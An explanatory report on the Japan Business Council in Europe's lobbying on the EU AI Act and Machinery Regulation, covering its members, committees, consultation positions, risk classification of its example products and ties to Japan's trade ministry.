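# The Japan Business Council in Europe and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

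## What JBCE is, whom it represents and how it lobbies

The Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE) is a Brussels association that represents companies of Japanese parentage to the institutions of the European Union (EU). It dates from 1999 and had 116 member companies in April 2026. Since 2020 it has lobbied on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

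Some JBCE members, such as Fujitsu and NEC, sell software and computing services. Many more sell physical goods. Toyota and Honda make cars, Canon and Sony make cameras, Yaskawa makes industrial robots, and Sysmex makes blood analysers. The AI Act matters to these manufacturers because it covers AI inside products. Software that reads a scan in a medical device, or that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near, can count as a high-risk AI system. Before putting such a system on the market, the manufacturer must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, in addition to the product-safety law it already follows.

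### Members, board and committees

JBCE had 26 members in 2000 and 64 in 2006, according to its slides of 29 November 2024 (JBCE, 2024). Membership hardly grew for the next six years, then climbed to 103 in 2023. The early members made electrical goods, electronics and precision machinery. Chemical companies, trading houses, steelmakers and makers of car parts followed, and later car manufacturers, tyre makers, banks and transport companies. Under the Tokyo Stock Exchange's sector classification, electronics and electrical companies made up 31% of the membership in 2024, chemicals 16%, automobiles 10% and trading 9%. A mixed group, including insurers, drug makers, food companies and glassmakers, made up another 26%.

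Member companies also supply the board. George Gillespie of Horiba, a maker of measuring instruments, became president in June 2026, according to JBCE's *Our Management* (2026). The vice-chairman comes from NEC, the treasurer from Canon, and eight other directors from companies including Bridgestone, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. Secretary General Michiyoshi Toya runs the permanent office.

JBCE's *Committees* lists six committees. A Planning Committee of board members and committee heads handles strategy and budget, and the other five cover policy on corporate sustainability, environment and energy, digital innovation, standards and conformity, and trade. The Digital Innovation Committee handles the AI Act, together with EU laws on data and cybersecurity. Marco Canton of Fujitsu chairs it, with Lars Brückner of NEC and Martin Bell of Panasonic as vice-chairs. Electronics companies therefore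 hold all the leading posts on the AI Act, though they make up under a third of JBCE's membership.

The Standards and Conformity Committee, under Inna Peda of Sony, follows technical standards and conformity assessment, the check by the maker or an outside body that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. JBCE lists the new assessments for AI among the committee's subjects. The committee took an early interest in AI. On 29 June 2021, ten weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, JBCE invited three speakers from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to report on standards for AI, cybersecurity and the circular economy (JBCE, 2021).

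AI is nonetheless a modest part of the association's work. JBCE's annual report for 2023 lists a secretariat of thirteen people. Two of its policy managers covered digital policy, one of whom also covered trade and corporate sustainability, while five covered environment and energy. JBCE's output shows a similar difference. Its *Environment & Energy Committee* page lists eleven papers and consultation replies from January to mid-October 2026, on subjects such as flame retardants, battery labels and recycled plastic.

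### How JBCE makes and delivers a position

According to JBCE's *Member Benefits*, JBCE bases its positions on the expertise and experience of its member companies. Once the board approves a company's application, the company can take part in committees, where its staff work alongside policy managers from the secretariat. JBCE contrasts its cross-sector approach with that of single-industry associations, and offers members the chance to press their case "with one voice".

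Gillespie told the general assembly in 2026 that "reaching consensus across industry is not always easy". JBCE issues the agreed text in its own name, so outside readers cannot tell which companies pressed for a given sentence or gave way on it.

The JBCE slides of 2024 include a chart, in Japanese, of how the Corporate Sustainability Committee lobbies at each stage of a law. No equivalent chart covers the digital committee, but the stages are those of any EU law:

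- Before the Commission proposes a bill, the committee answers public consultations, meets the Commission officials in charge, writes position papers on the direction of policy and looks for allies among other associations.
- Once the bill is out, the committee analyses it, forms a view on the text and on amendments, and takes that view to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
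- After adoption, it collects questions about how the law will work, puts them to the Commission, and lets members compare how they are preparing.

For example, the committee lobbied on amendments to the EU's rules for company sustainability reports. It met the Parliament's lead negotiator and the French government, which then chaired the Council.

The people who present JBCE's positions usually have a second employer. Canton (2025) presented JBCE's wishes for digital cooperation in *Shaping Expectations for Japan-EU Digital Policy, Industry, and Innovation* both as committee chair and as Fujitsu's Senior European Affairs Executive. This arrangement is common in trade associations, but it can make a committee chair's statements hard to distinguish from those of a large member company.

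By its own count, JBCE produced 50 position papers and held 57 external meetings and 46 events between April 2025 and March 2026. These totals cover all the subjects JBCE works on, and they do not measure how often officials changed a text in response.

Two other organisations often appear alongside JBCE. Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is based in Tokyo and represents large companies there, mainly to the Japanese government. DIGITALEUROPE represents the digital technology industry in Brussels, regardless of the parent company's nationality. JBCE and DIGITALEUROPE issued a joint statement when the EU reviewed its older rules on non-financial reporting.

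### What the EU's lobbying register shows

JBCE is listed under number 68368571120-55 in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their activities. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* counted 17,269 organisations in the register, 47% of them companies, business groups or trade associations. The Commission and the Parliament require registration for certain kinds of contact, but Transparency International EU pointed to a serious loophole that lets members of the Parliament meet unregistered lobbyists.

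An entry for a research company of the Japanese NEC group, republished on the website LobbyFacts as *NEC Laboratories Europe GmbH*, shows what kind of information the register holds. For the year to March 2023, the company declared lobbying costs of €200,000 to €299,999 and three lobbyists, together equal to three quarters of a full-time post. It had no passes to the Parliament and no high-level meetings with the Commission. It named ten EU files and funding programmes as targets, including the AI regulation.

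A single cost band covers all ten files, so readers cannot work out how much the company spent on the AI Act. The same problem arises with an association that lobbies on subjects ranging from chemicals to trade. A count of high-level meetings also leaves out contacts with the lower-level officials who draft most of the text.

JBCE's members also lobby on their own account. LobbyFacts' *Toyota Motor Europe* records that Toyota's European company declared lobbying costs of €700,000 to €799,999 for the year to March 2024 and listed JBCE among the many associations it belongs to. If a law includes something a Japanese car maker wanted, the request may therefore have come through JBCE, another association or the company itself.

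Lobbyists report these figures themselves. Euronews (2025) reported that in February 2025 the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argued that only a legally binding register would allow meaningful sanctions for inaccurate data.

### Ties to the Japanese state

JBCE has briefed the Japanese government on European AI policy and urged it to lobby. On 5 March 2021, nearly seven weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, JBCE's secretary general addressed a study group of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). *欧州AI政策について* ("On European AI Policy"; 長宗, 2021), the slides for the talk, covered the Commission's plans, the reactions of companies, civil society and member states, and JBCE's own analysis of where the main party groups in the Parliament stood. On the last slide, JBCE called for both government and industry to lobby actively and strategically,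 considering whom to approach, when and where.

The same slides described JBCE as a non-profit registered in Belgium and listed lobbying first among its activities. JBCE's English-language *About Us* uses a softer phrase, saying the association contributes to public policy "by sharing our members’ expertise with decision-makers". One slide bears the copyright mark of JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, so JBCE was at least reusing the agency's material.

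JBCE says it also helped to plan a public dialogue between METI and the Commission in October 2024 on the EU's due diligence law for companies, and sat on the panel. The host was the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation, which began in 1987 as a joint venture of METI and the Commission (Tamura, in *Message from Dr Akihiko "Aki" Tamura, Japan-side Managing Director*). A newsletter from the European Business Council in Japan (EBC, 2025) announced a webinar on the EU's carbon border levy that JBCE and the Centre organised in cooperation with JETRO's Brussels office. JBCE also takes part in the EU-Japan Business Round Table, a yearly meeting of business leaders from both sides that sends joint recommendations to both governments.

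JBCE's published staff lists do not show whether METI or JETRO also lends it staff. The lists in JBCE's 2023 annual report and on its 2024 page give job titles and subjects but not home employers. When JBCE announced the arrival of an earlier secretary general, Kitayoshi Tsumita, it did not say where he had worked before.

METI's *Fukunaga Tetsuro*, a biography of an official who joined the ministry in 1991, records that he headed the Brussels office of a different organisation, the Japan Machinery Center for Trade and Investment, from 2013 to 2017. His case makes it reasonable to ask whether METI has also seconded officials to JBCE, but it is not evidence that it has. The documents show an exchange of information, some shared events and one explicit appeal for coordinated lobbying, but not that METI directed JBCE's positions.

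### The AI Act in outline

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems have only transparency duties. For example, chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses have no specific duties.

An AI system is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and EU product law already requires an outside body to check that product. Many medical devices and some machines fall into this group. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification. A camera's autofocus is therefore not high-risk, but software that identifies people from the camera's pictures may be.

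The AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under that law.

Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or has it developed and places it on the market. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and carry out the conformity assessment. A company in Japan that sells such a system in the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

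The deployer, which the 2021 proposal called the "user", uses the system professionally. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the system runs and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. The meaning of "substantially" therefore matters a good deal to companies that update or adapt equipment after its sale.

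The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying a number for each product. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, supply that detail. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but they must then show that their method is good enough. The standards committees therefore determine much of what the law costs a manufacturer in practice, which explains why JBCE follows AI through two committees.

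The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations, and the Parliament's 2023 text called the models "foundation models". Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties.

The Commission consulted twice before drafting the law, first on its White Paper on AI and then, in July 2020, on an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out policy options and invites comment. Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The early dates below come from 長宗, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from the JBCE annual report, which misprints the year of the proposal as 2022.

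| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI and opens a consultation |
| July 2020 | The Commission publishes the inception impact assessment |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position; trilogues start the same month |
| 8 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
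| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026.

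## The 2020 consultations: regulate only high-risk AI and leave the details to industry

JBCE answered both consultations the Commission held before it drafted the AI Act. By September 2020 it had accepted that the EU would pass a binding law. It wanted that law to cover only high-risk AI, with industry working out the details.

### The White Paper and the Japanese replies

In its White Paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to risk. An application would be high-risk if its sector and its use together made serious physical or psychological harm likely. Example sectors included healthcare, transport and energy. In a later summary for METI, JBCE's secretary general, 長宗, listed six kinds of requirement for high-risk applications: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification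 (recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features).

A high-risk system would also need a conformity assessment before sale and further assessments during its lifetime. The assessment before sale might include an inspection of the system's algorithms and data sets. Companies outside the EU would face the same checks. If a system failed them, the provider might have to retrain it inside the EU. The Commission considered a voluntary label for all other AI.

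JBCE (2020) announced its response in a notice of 15 June, which briefly summarises it and links to the full position paper. According to the notice, JBCE welcomed a common European approach. It asked for further consultation with industry before any regulation took effect, because AI changes quickly and its risks depend on context, purpose and application. The notice does not mention the six requirements, so it does not show whether JBCE objected to any of them.

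Other Japanese organisations replied within the same few days. *Public Consultation on the White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is dated 12 June and comes from the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert group hosted by Japan's communications ministry. JEITA (2020), the Japanese electronics industry association, sent its paper on 13 June.

Keidanren's *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), dated 10 June, goes through the Commission's text passage by passage. Keidanren thought it premature to define and regulate high-risk AI at all, and wanted guidelines instead. In its view AI is "simply a tool", and the risk comes from the way people use it. It also raised practical objections:

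- Developers cannot guarantee "sufficiently representative" training data while the term has no clear definition.
- Keeping every data set is expensive and may conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal information.
- Some systems use random numbers when they learn, so an inspector may not be able to reproduce their results exactly.
- A duty to retrain systems in the EU could become a way of making foreign companies use local content or transfer technology.
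- Human oversight should be unnecessary where an AI system checks its own actions more accurately, or with less bias, than a person would.

The objection to human oversight is the most open to dispute, because someone still has to show that the system checks itself better than a person can check it.

Several of Keidanren's points reappear in the slides that 長宗 showed METI in March 2021. One column lists concerns about the White Paper: keeping all data sets is unrealistic, hasty demands for human involvement could hold back innovation, and algorithms and training methods are trade secrets that officials should inspect only under clear rules. The concerns are unattributed, but JBCE evidently thought them worth passing on.

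### Why JBCE chose Option 4

In the inception impact assessment of July 2020, the Commission set out four options for AI:

- **Option 1:** "soft law", meaning non-binding measures to encourage industry to act, with no EU legislation.
- **Option 2:** a voluntary labelling scheme.
- **Option 3:** binding requirements, either for (a) one category such as remote biometric identification, (b) high-risk applications, or (c) all AI applications.
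- **Option 4:** a combination of the other options, depending on the level of risk.

JBCE's two-page *Reply to Inception Impact Assessment on AI*, dated 10 September 2020, recommended Option 4, which could produce either a light law or a heavy one. JBCE wanted to combine binding rules for high-risk AI, as in Option 3(b), with the reliance on industry in Option 1. According to 長宗, DIGITALEUROPE took nearly the same position, combining industry-led measures with targeted duties for specific high-risk applications.

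JBCE used the term "soft law" differently from the Commission, whose Option 1 offered soft law as an alternative to legislation. JBCE proposed that the EU institutions legislate the principles and the basic framework, and that industry then determine the details of each requirement. For example, the law might require a blood analyser's software to be accurate, while industry would decide how to test it and what error rate to accept. JBCE argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to fix detailed rules in advance or amend them in time.

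Keidanren's *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) reproduces a passage in which the Commission had already given a reason for caution about voluntary commitments. The Commission wrote that, other things being equal, users have more trust in legal requirements that they can enforce in court. JBCE's proposal only partly addresses this argument, because a user could rely on the general principle in court but would still depend on industry's view of what the principle requires.

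The AI Act's harmonised standards are fairly close to what JBCE described, although standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, so industry does not write them alone.

Keidanren commented on the same day as JBCE and was less accommodating. It still considered a definition of high-risk AI premature and favoured soft law wherever existing rules left a gap. It rejected Option 3(c), arguing that many applications, such as those that optimise production or energy use, pose no risk to safety or fundamental rights. JBCE also wanted light rules but no longer contested the need for a law on high-risk AI.

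JBCE welcomed the White Paper's definition of high-risk AI, which was based on sector and use, and asked for clear criteria developed with industry. 長宗 reported that civil-society groups found the definition too narrow and wanted it to include automated decision-making systems. Their point is strongest for harms unrelated to physical safety. For example, software that screens job applicants can discriminate without malfunctioning, even in a sector that is not considered dangerous.

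### New checks, a new authority and existing law

JBCE wrote that new checks before sale, such as tests, algorithm verification, inspections and certification, "could be disproportionate for certain applications". But it supported further discussion of a credible way to check AI throughout its lifetime, which matters for systems that keep learning after sale. Keidanren was more specific in its White Paper comments, proposing that developers and service providers be able to assess themselves, since authorities would struggle to find enough qualified staff.

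JBCE thought a new independent AI authority would add little value because some potentially high-risk sectors already had strict rules that applied before sale. It wanted those rules to continue to apply, with amendments if necessary. Civil-society groups wanted an AI authority at EU level. JBCE's argument works well for a scanner or a car, which regulators already examine, but less well for recruitment software, which has no product-safety regulator.

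JBCE took its argument about existing law to officials that autumn at the 10th EU-Japan ICT Strategies Workshop, which JBCE (2020) reported on 1 October. JBCE said the EU should use existing legislation, such as car and medical law, to avoid regulating the same product twice. Lars Brückner, vice-chair of its Digital Innovation Committee, also argued there that the EU and Japan share values on human rights and safety, which could make their systems of AI governance compatible.

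Brückner presented the September reply at another JBCE event. Irina Orssich, who led the AI team in the Commission's digital department, also spoke there and said the Commission would propose a regulatory framework in early 2021. According to JBCE, staff from Fujitsu Laboratories and NEC then described real uses of AI.

### Facial recognition

JBCE opposed a general ban on facial recognition, saying it would compromise innovation and competitiveness. It wanted the law to distinguish between uses of biometric data and leave out those that are not high-risk. JBCE accepted that some remote biometric identification in public spaces could be high-risk, but argued that companies should be allowed to supply such systems as long as the systems met the future requirements.

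Keidanren asked for more latitude. In June it had opposed uniform regulation of face recognition in public places, even where people could not consent, citing its use for immigration procedures, crime prevention and other public purposes.

The Commission's consultation on the White Paper showed considerable support for a ban. According to 長宗, 28% of respondents wanted to prohibit biometric identification in public places, and another 29% thought it needed a specific law or similar measure. Only 6% were satisfied with the existing situation. Businesses were more permissive, with 30% willing to allow the technology in public under certain conditions.

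European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, campaigned for legal limits on biometric mass surveillance. It wrote to the Commission in January 2021 and in February promoted a petition under the EU's citizens' initiative procedure, which requires a million signatures. EDRi objects to such surveillance even when the technology works well. JBCE's condition of compliance does not resolve this objection, because a system that meets every requirement on accuracy and documentation can still track everyone who crosses a public square.

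The AI Act prohibits one important use of remote biometric identification, but it does not impose the general ban that JBCE had feared. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from using it in real time in publicly accessible spaces, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Annex III classifies other remote biometric identification as high-risk, so providers can sell it if they meet the requirements.

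### JBCE's low-risk examples under the present law

In September 2020, JBCE listed applications that it considered not to be high-risk, including driver assistance, industrial robots, air conditioning and "emotion visualization". JBCE did not explain its choices individually, and the AI Act did not yet exist, but its view of risk can still be compared directly with the one that legislators adopted.

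Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers products that need a third-party conformity assessment under one of the EU laws in Annex I, and their safety components. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Article 5 separately prohibits certain practices.

Whether many of JBCE's examples count as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 6(1a), which excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), such a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

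These amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The table therefore shows how the law classifies JBCE's examples, but most of the resulting duties do not apply yet.

| JBCE's example | Position under the AI Act | Main provisions |
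|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance and monitoring | Likely high-risk, with duties set through vehicle law | Articles 2(2), 3(14) and 6(1); Annex I, Section B |
| Biometric unlocking and starting of cars | Normally not high-risk | Article 3(41); Annex III, point 1(a); recitals 15 and 17 |
| Navigation with voice recognition, telematics | Normally not high-risk | Article 6(1a) and (1b) |
| Industrial robots and laser processing machines | Depends on the AI's function and the type of machine | Articles 2(2), 3(14) and 6(1); Annex I, Section B |
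| Real-time data analysers | Depends on use | Article 6(1) and (2); Annex III, point 4 |
| Air conditioning | Normally not high-risk | Article 6(1a) and (1b) |
| Autofocus and smile detection | Normally not high-risk | Article 3(39); recital 18 |
| ID cards | Not high-risk if the system only confirms identity | Annex III, point 1(a) |
| Emotion visualisation | High-risk if it infers emotions from biometric data; prohibited in workplaces and schools, with exceptions | Articles 3(39), 5(1)(f), 6(2) and 50(3); Annex III, point 1(c); recitals 18 and 44 |

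For products, the best guide to the reasoning is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the amendments. The guidelines are not binding. The general part of the same package, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

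The Commission uses lane assistance in cars as an example of a safety component. A manufacturer may intend it only to make driving more pleasant, but it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. The law therefore classifies it differently from JBCE. However, vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I, so Article 2(2) leaves the detailed duties to that law, which is close to what JBCE requested at the EU-Japan workshop.

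A driver-monitoring camera that detects tiredness does not perform emotion recognition, because recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state. It may still be a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent accidents. If the same camera infers that the driver is angry, the rules on emotion recognition also apply.

In a factory, a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its working area has a safety function. Software that plans a faster route for the robot's arm has no safety function, but it can still be a safety component if a fault could injure someone. The same applies to a laser cutter. In all these cases, the AI is high-risk only if machinery law puts the product in a category that requires third-party assessment or an equivalent safeguard. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B, so the detailed duties will come through machinery law, just as those for cars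 come through vehicle law.

A data analyser can be high-risk or not, depending on its use. The Commission regards detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function, but not optimising output. If an employer uses the analyser to evaluate individual workers, it can be high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III.

The Commission expects most AI in thermostats and air purifiers to fall outside the high-risk category, since a failure usually causes discomfort or higher bills. The same reasoning supports JBCE's position on air conditioning. By contrast, the Commission describes a gas appliance whose AI saves fuel but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. That possible failure makes the AI a safety component, even though saving energy is not a safety function.

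JBCE was right about unlocking a car by face or fingerprint, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A car that works out which of several family members is at the door would also normally fall outside the category of remote identification, which takes place without a person's active involvement. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* gives a sensor at a door as an example of identification with conscious participation, which the Commission's draft does not treat as high-risk.

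Recital 18 of the text that the European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted distinguishes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, from inferring an emotion. A camera can therefore release its shutter when someone smiles without being an emotion recognition system, but it may become one if it also labels that person "happy".

JBCE and the legislators differ most on "emotion visualization". JBCE did not describe the product, but a system that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data is high-risk under Annex III unless a narrow exemption in Article 6(3) applies. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators doubted the scientific basis of the technology because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations (Recital 44).

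For example, a call centre could not use a dashboard that infers employees' emotions from their voices and shows them to supervisors. If the dashboard analysed callers instead, it would normally be high-risk, and Article 50(3) would require the company to tell callers about it. These rules would not cover a dashboard that used only typed messages, because such text is not biometric data.

JBCE's list was sound for most consumer conveniences but less reliable where one product name covers several functions, as with robots and data analysers. JBCE had asked for clear criteria to separate high from low risk, and the criteria legislators chose depend more on function and use than on the type of product.

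### What JBCE told METI in March 2021

The METI briefing shows how JBCE saw the political contest over the coming law. The White Paper consultation had drawn 1,215 responses, 352 of them (29%) from businesses and similar respondents. 長宗 took the detailed results from a November 2020 Commission summary.

Industry supported a risk-based approach but thought the definition of high-risk AI too vague and broad. In the survey, 55% of industry respondents wanted to confine new legal duties to high-risk AI, and 42% preferred to revise existing law. But 19% said new legislation was necessary, and nearly half of these were small or medium-sized businesses. Among civil-society respondents, 56% wanted new legislation, and they opposed confining it to high-risk AI.

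The two sides also differed on who should pay when AI causes harm. More than 70% of civil-society respondents supported revising the EU's product liability law, while industry was divided.

JBCE's positions were common among large companies. The European car makers' association ACEA wanted to add AI rules to existing vehicle regulation, and Philips considered medical device law sufficient for its products. This makes it hard to attribute any later concession on existing product law to JBCE in particular.

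JBCE also analysed lawmakers' positions for METI. It considered the centre-right European People's Party group in the Parliament partly in line with industry, as the group favoured flexible regulation and opposed both a new EU authority and a ban on facial recognition. The centrist Renew Europe group also opposed a new authority but wanted strict tests and audits. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats wanted strict standards, a new authority and a moratorium on facial recognition.

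In October 2020, fourteen member states, including France, Poland and Sweden, signed a paper that supported the risk-based approach and warned against excessive burdens on industry. Germany, which did not sign, criticised the simple division into high-risk and other AI. It wanted several levels of risk and a definition that also took account of health, democracy and the environment.

With the Parliament and the member states both divided, 長宗 ended with the appeal for government and industry to lobby actively.

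## The 2021 proposal and the negotiations to 2023

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed both the AI Act and a new regulation on machinery, and JBCE commented on both. Its machinery paper sets out its arguments in full, but its views on the AI Act appear in a short notice and one page of its annual report for 2023.

### Briefings and first feedback

One week after the proposal, on 28 April, JBCE's Digital Innovation Committee met three officials from the Commission's digital department: Irina Orssich, Salvatore Scalzo and Tatjana Evas. According to JBCE's *Debriefing on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Orssich explained the proposal and her colleagues helped answer questions. The committee said it would continue to discuss the Act with them.

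The same officials returned for a second session. Despite its title, JBCE's *2nd Debriefing on AI Act* mainly covers the 2021 review of the Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of investment and policy measures that the Commission had agreed with the member states.

The consultation on the proposal closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 replies, according to JD Supra. JBCE announced its "initial feedback" in an undated notice. JBCE supported a horizontal framework (a single law for AI in all sectors) and asked for a balance between regulation and innovation. It thought this balance depended on a clear definition of AI, clear responsibilities for providers and users, and work on standards with international organisations.

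The proposal defined an AI system as software that used a technique listed in an annex and produced outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", as quoted by the University of Aberdeen. The annex included logic-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning, so a program that forecast sales with ordinary statistics might have qualified. Some European critics feared that the definition could cover most software, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *EUのAI規則案や米国におけるAIに関する法・倫理についての欧米における意見* ("Western opinions on the EU's draft AI regulation and on AI law and ethics in the US").

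JBCE considered "autonomy" the key difference between AI and other software, and welcomed a definition aligned with the OECD's. The final Act adopts this approach. Article 3(1) drops the list of techniques and covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user would become the provider of a high-risk system if it changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified it. Article 25 of the final Act keeps this rule and normally requires the original provider to give the new one the information and technical access it needs to comply. For example, a hospital that adapts imaging software to diagnose a different disease can become the provider.

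JBCE also wanted a clearer definition of "substantial modification" for systems that change after sale. The proposal's definition covered any change that affected compliance or altered the intended purpose. Article 3(23) of the Act limits it to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. A manufacturer can therefore include planned retraining in its first assessment, but must still decide whether an unplanned update affects compliance.

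For standards, the main issue was who would write the technical details. Article 41 of the proposal let the Commission write "common specifications" whenever it considered harmonised standards insufficient. The Act adopted in 2024 lets it do so only after requesting a standard, and only if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. Under Article 40 of the Act, standards writers should also take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values and interests.

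### Keidanren's detailed objections

Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* comments on the proposal article by article. The Japanese version is dated 6 August 2021. Keidanren wrote on its own behalf, so the paper is not evidence of JBCE's position, but like JBCE it asked for a clearer definition of "substantial modification".

One objection was to Article 10 of the proposal, which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Keidanren wanted duties that companies could realistically meet and verify. Legislators largely accepted this point, and the final text requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

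Keidanren also opposed a duty to consider the geographical setting in which a system would operate. It argued that the duty would make it hard to learn from globally uniform data, and that evaluating individual characteristics could itself create bias. Legislators kept the duty. It is sensible because a medical scanner trained on patients in one country may perform worse elsewhere.

The proposal gave market surveillance authorities access to source code when they needed it to assess a high-risk system. Keidanren said source code was a vital company resource and that the EU-Japan trade agreement prohibited demands for access to it. It proposed that authorities first ask companies for an explanation. Article 74(13) of the Act comes close to this by allowing authorities to request source code only if they need it to assess conformity, and only after tests and checks based on the documentation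 have proved insufficient.

Keidanren was less successful on misuse. It wanted users to be responsible for misuse that a provider had warned them about. The Act gives users their own duties, but providers must still assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if they have warned against it. Keidanren also wanted industry representatives on the European AI Board, but the Act reserves membership for the member states and gives industry seats on a separate advisory forum.

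Keidanren also asked the EU to clarify the duties of companies outside the EU that sell no AI system there but whose systems produce something used there, such as a video. Article 2(1)(c) of the Act still covers such companies, though Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU. In a talk summarised by the University of Tokyo (2024), Professor Yoshinaga warned that Japanese companies could fall under this provision.

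### The Machinery Regulation

An industrial robot with AI could fall under both laws proposed in April 2021. JBCE had anticipated the overlap. In his March 2021 slides for METI, 長宗 had reported that the EU was considering AI requirements in its laws on machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. Germany had suggested the idea while it chaired the Council. He also listed the choice between a horizontal law and sector laws among the main issues for the coming negotiations.

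JBCE's *Proposal for a Regulation on Machinery Products*, dated 6 August 2021, welcomed the Commission's text overall but opposed its AI provisions. JBCE wanted machinery law to set technology-neutral safety requirements and leave out AI and human-robot collaboration. A neutral rule might require that a robot not injure a nearby worker, whether it detects the worker with a light barrier or a trained vision system.

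JBCE applied this argument to all laws under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product legislation. These laws differ in scope, so separate AI requirements in each could produce conflicting rules for the same product. However, a purely neutral rule does not specify how a manufacturer should test a safety system whose behaviour changes as it learns.

The Commission also wanted mandatory third-party assessment for every type of machinery on a high-risk list, even if the manufacturer followed harmonised standards. JBCE said this would raise costs and delay sales, and that self-assessment had worked well under the existing directive. The decision on third-party assessment affected how much of the AI in machines would count as high-risk under the AI Act.

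Robotics executives held similar views and asked for self-declaration under both laws, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry*. But Japanese manufacturers did not all publicly oppose AI rules in machinery law. KHL's *Hitachi welcomes AI technology update to Europe's Machinery Directive* reports that Hitachi Construction Machinery Europe supported the new regulation, including its safety rules for AI. The company's president called the proposal "a major milestone".

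JBCE asked the Commission to align its standardisation requests with ISO and IEC international standards, so that companies selling in several markets would face fewer differences. It also asked the Commission not to adopt technical specifications as an alternative to harmonised standards. The Commission had described these specifications as a fallback in case the standards bodies failed to deliver standards. By 2023 JBCE accepted them in exceptional cases, provided the Commission assessed their impact and consulted industry early.

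The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, in June 2023, and it will apply from January 2027. According to EUbusiness, it introduces rules for autonomous machines, human-machine collaboration and AI, and requires third-party certification for six categories. The table compares the regulation with JBCE's main requests.

| JBCE's request in 2021 | Machinery Regulation as adopted |
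|---|---|
| Leave out AI and human-robot collaboration | Annex III sets requirements for self-evolving systems and for machines that share a space with people |
| Keep self-assessment | Third-party assessment for six categories, including machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and can change their own behaviour; self-assessment for other listed machines if they fully follow the relevant harmonised standards |
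| Follow ISO and IEC standards | Harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, but they need not match international ones |
| No Commission specifications | Article 20 allows them if the standards bodies refuse or fail to deliver a suitable standard |
| Leave cybersecurity to voluntary certification | Annex III requires protection against corruption of safety-related software and data; EU cybersecurity certification can help to prove compliance |
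| Deal with software updates elsewhere | A digital change can count as a substantial modification |
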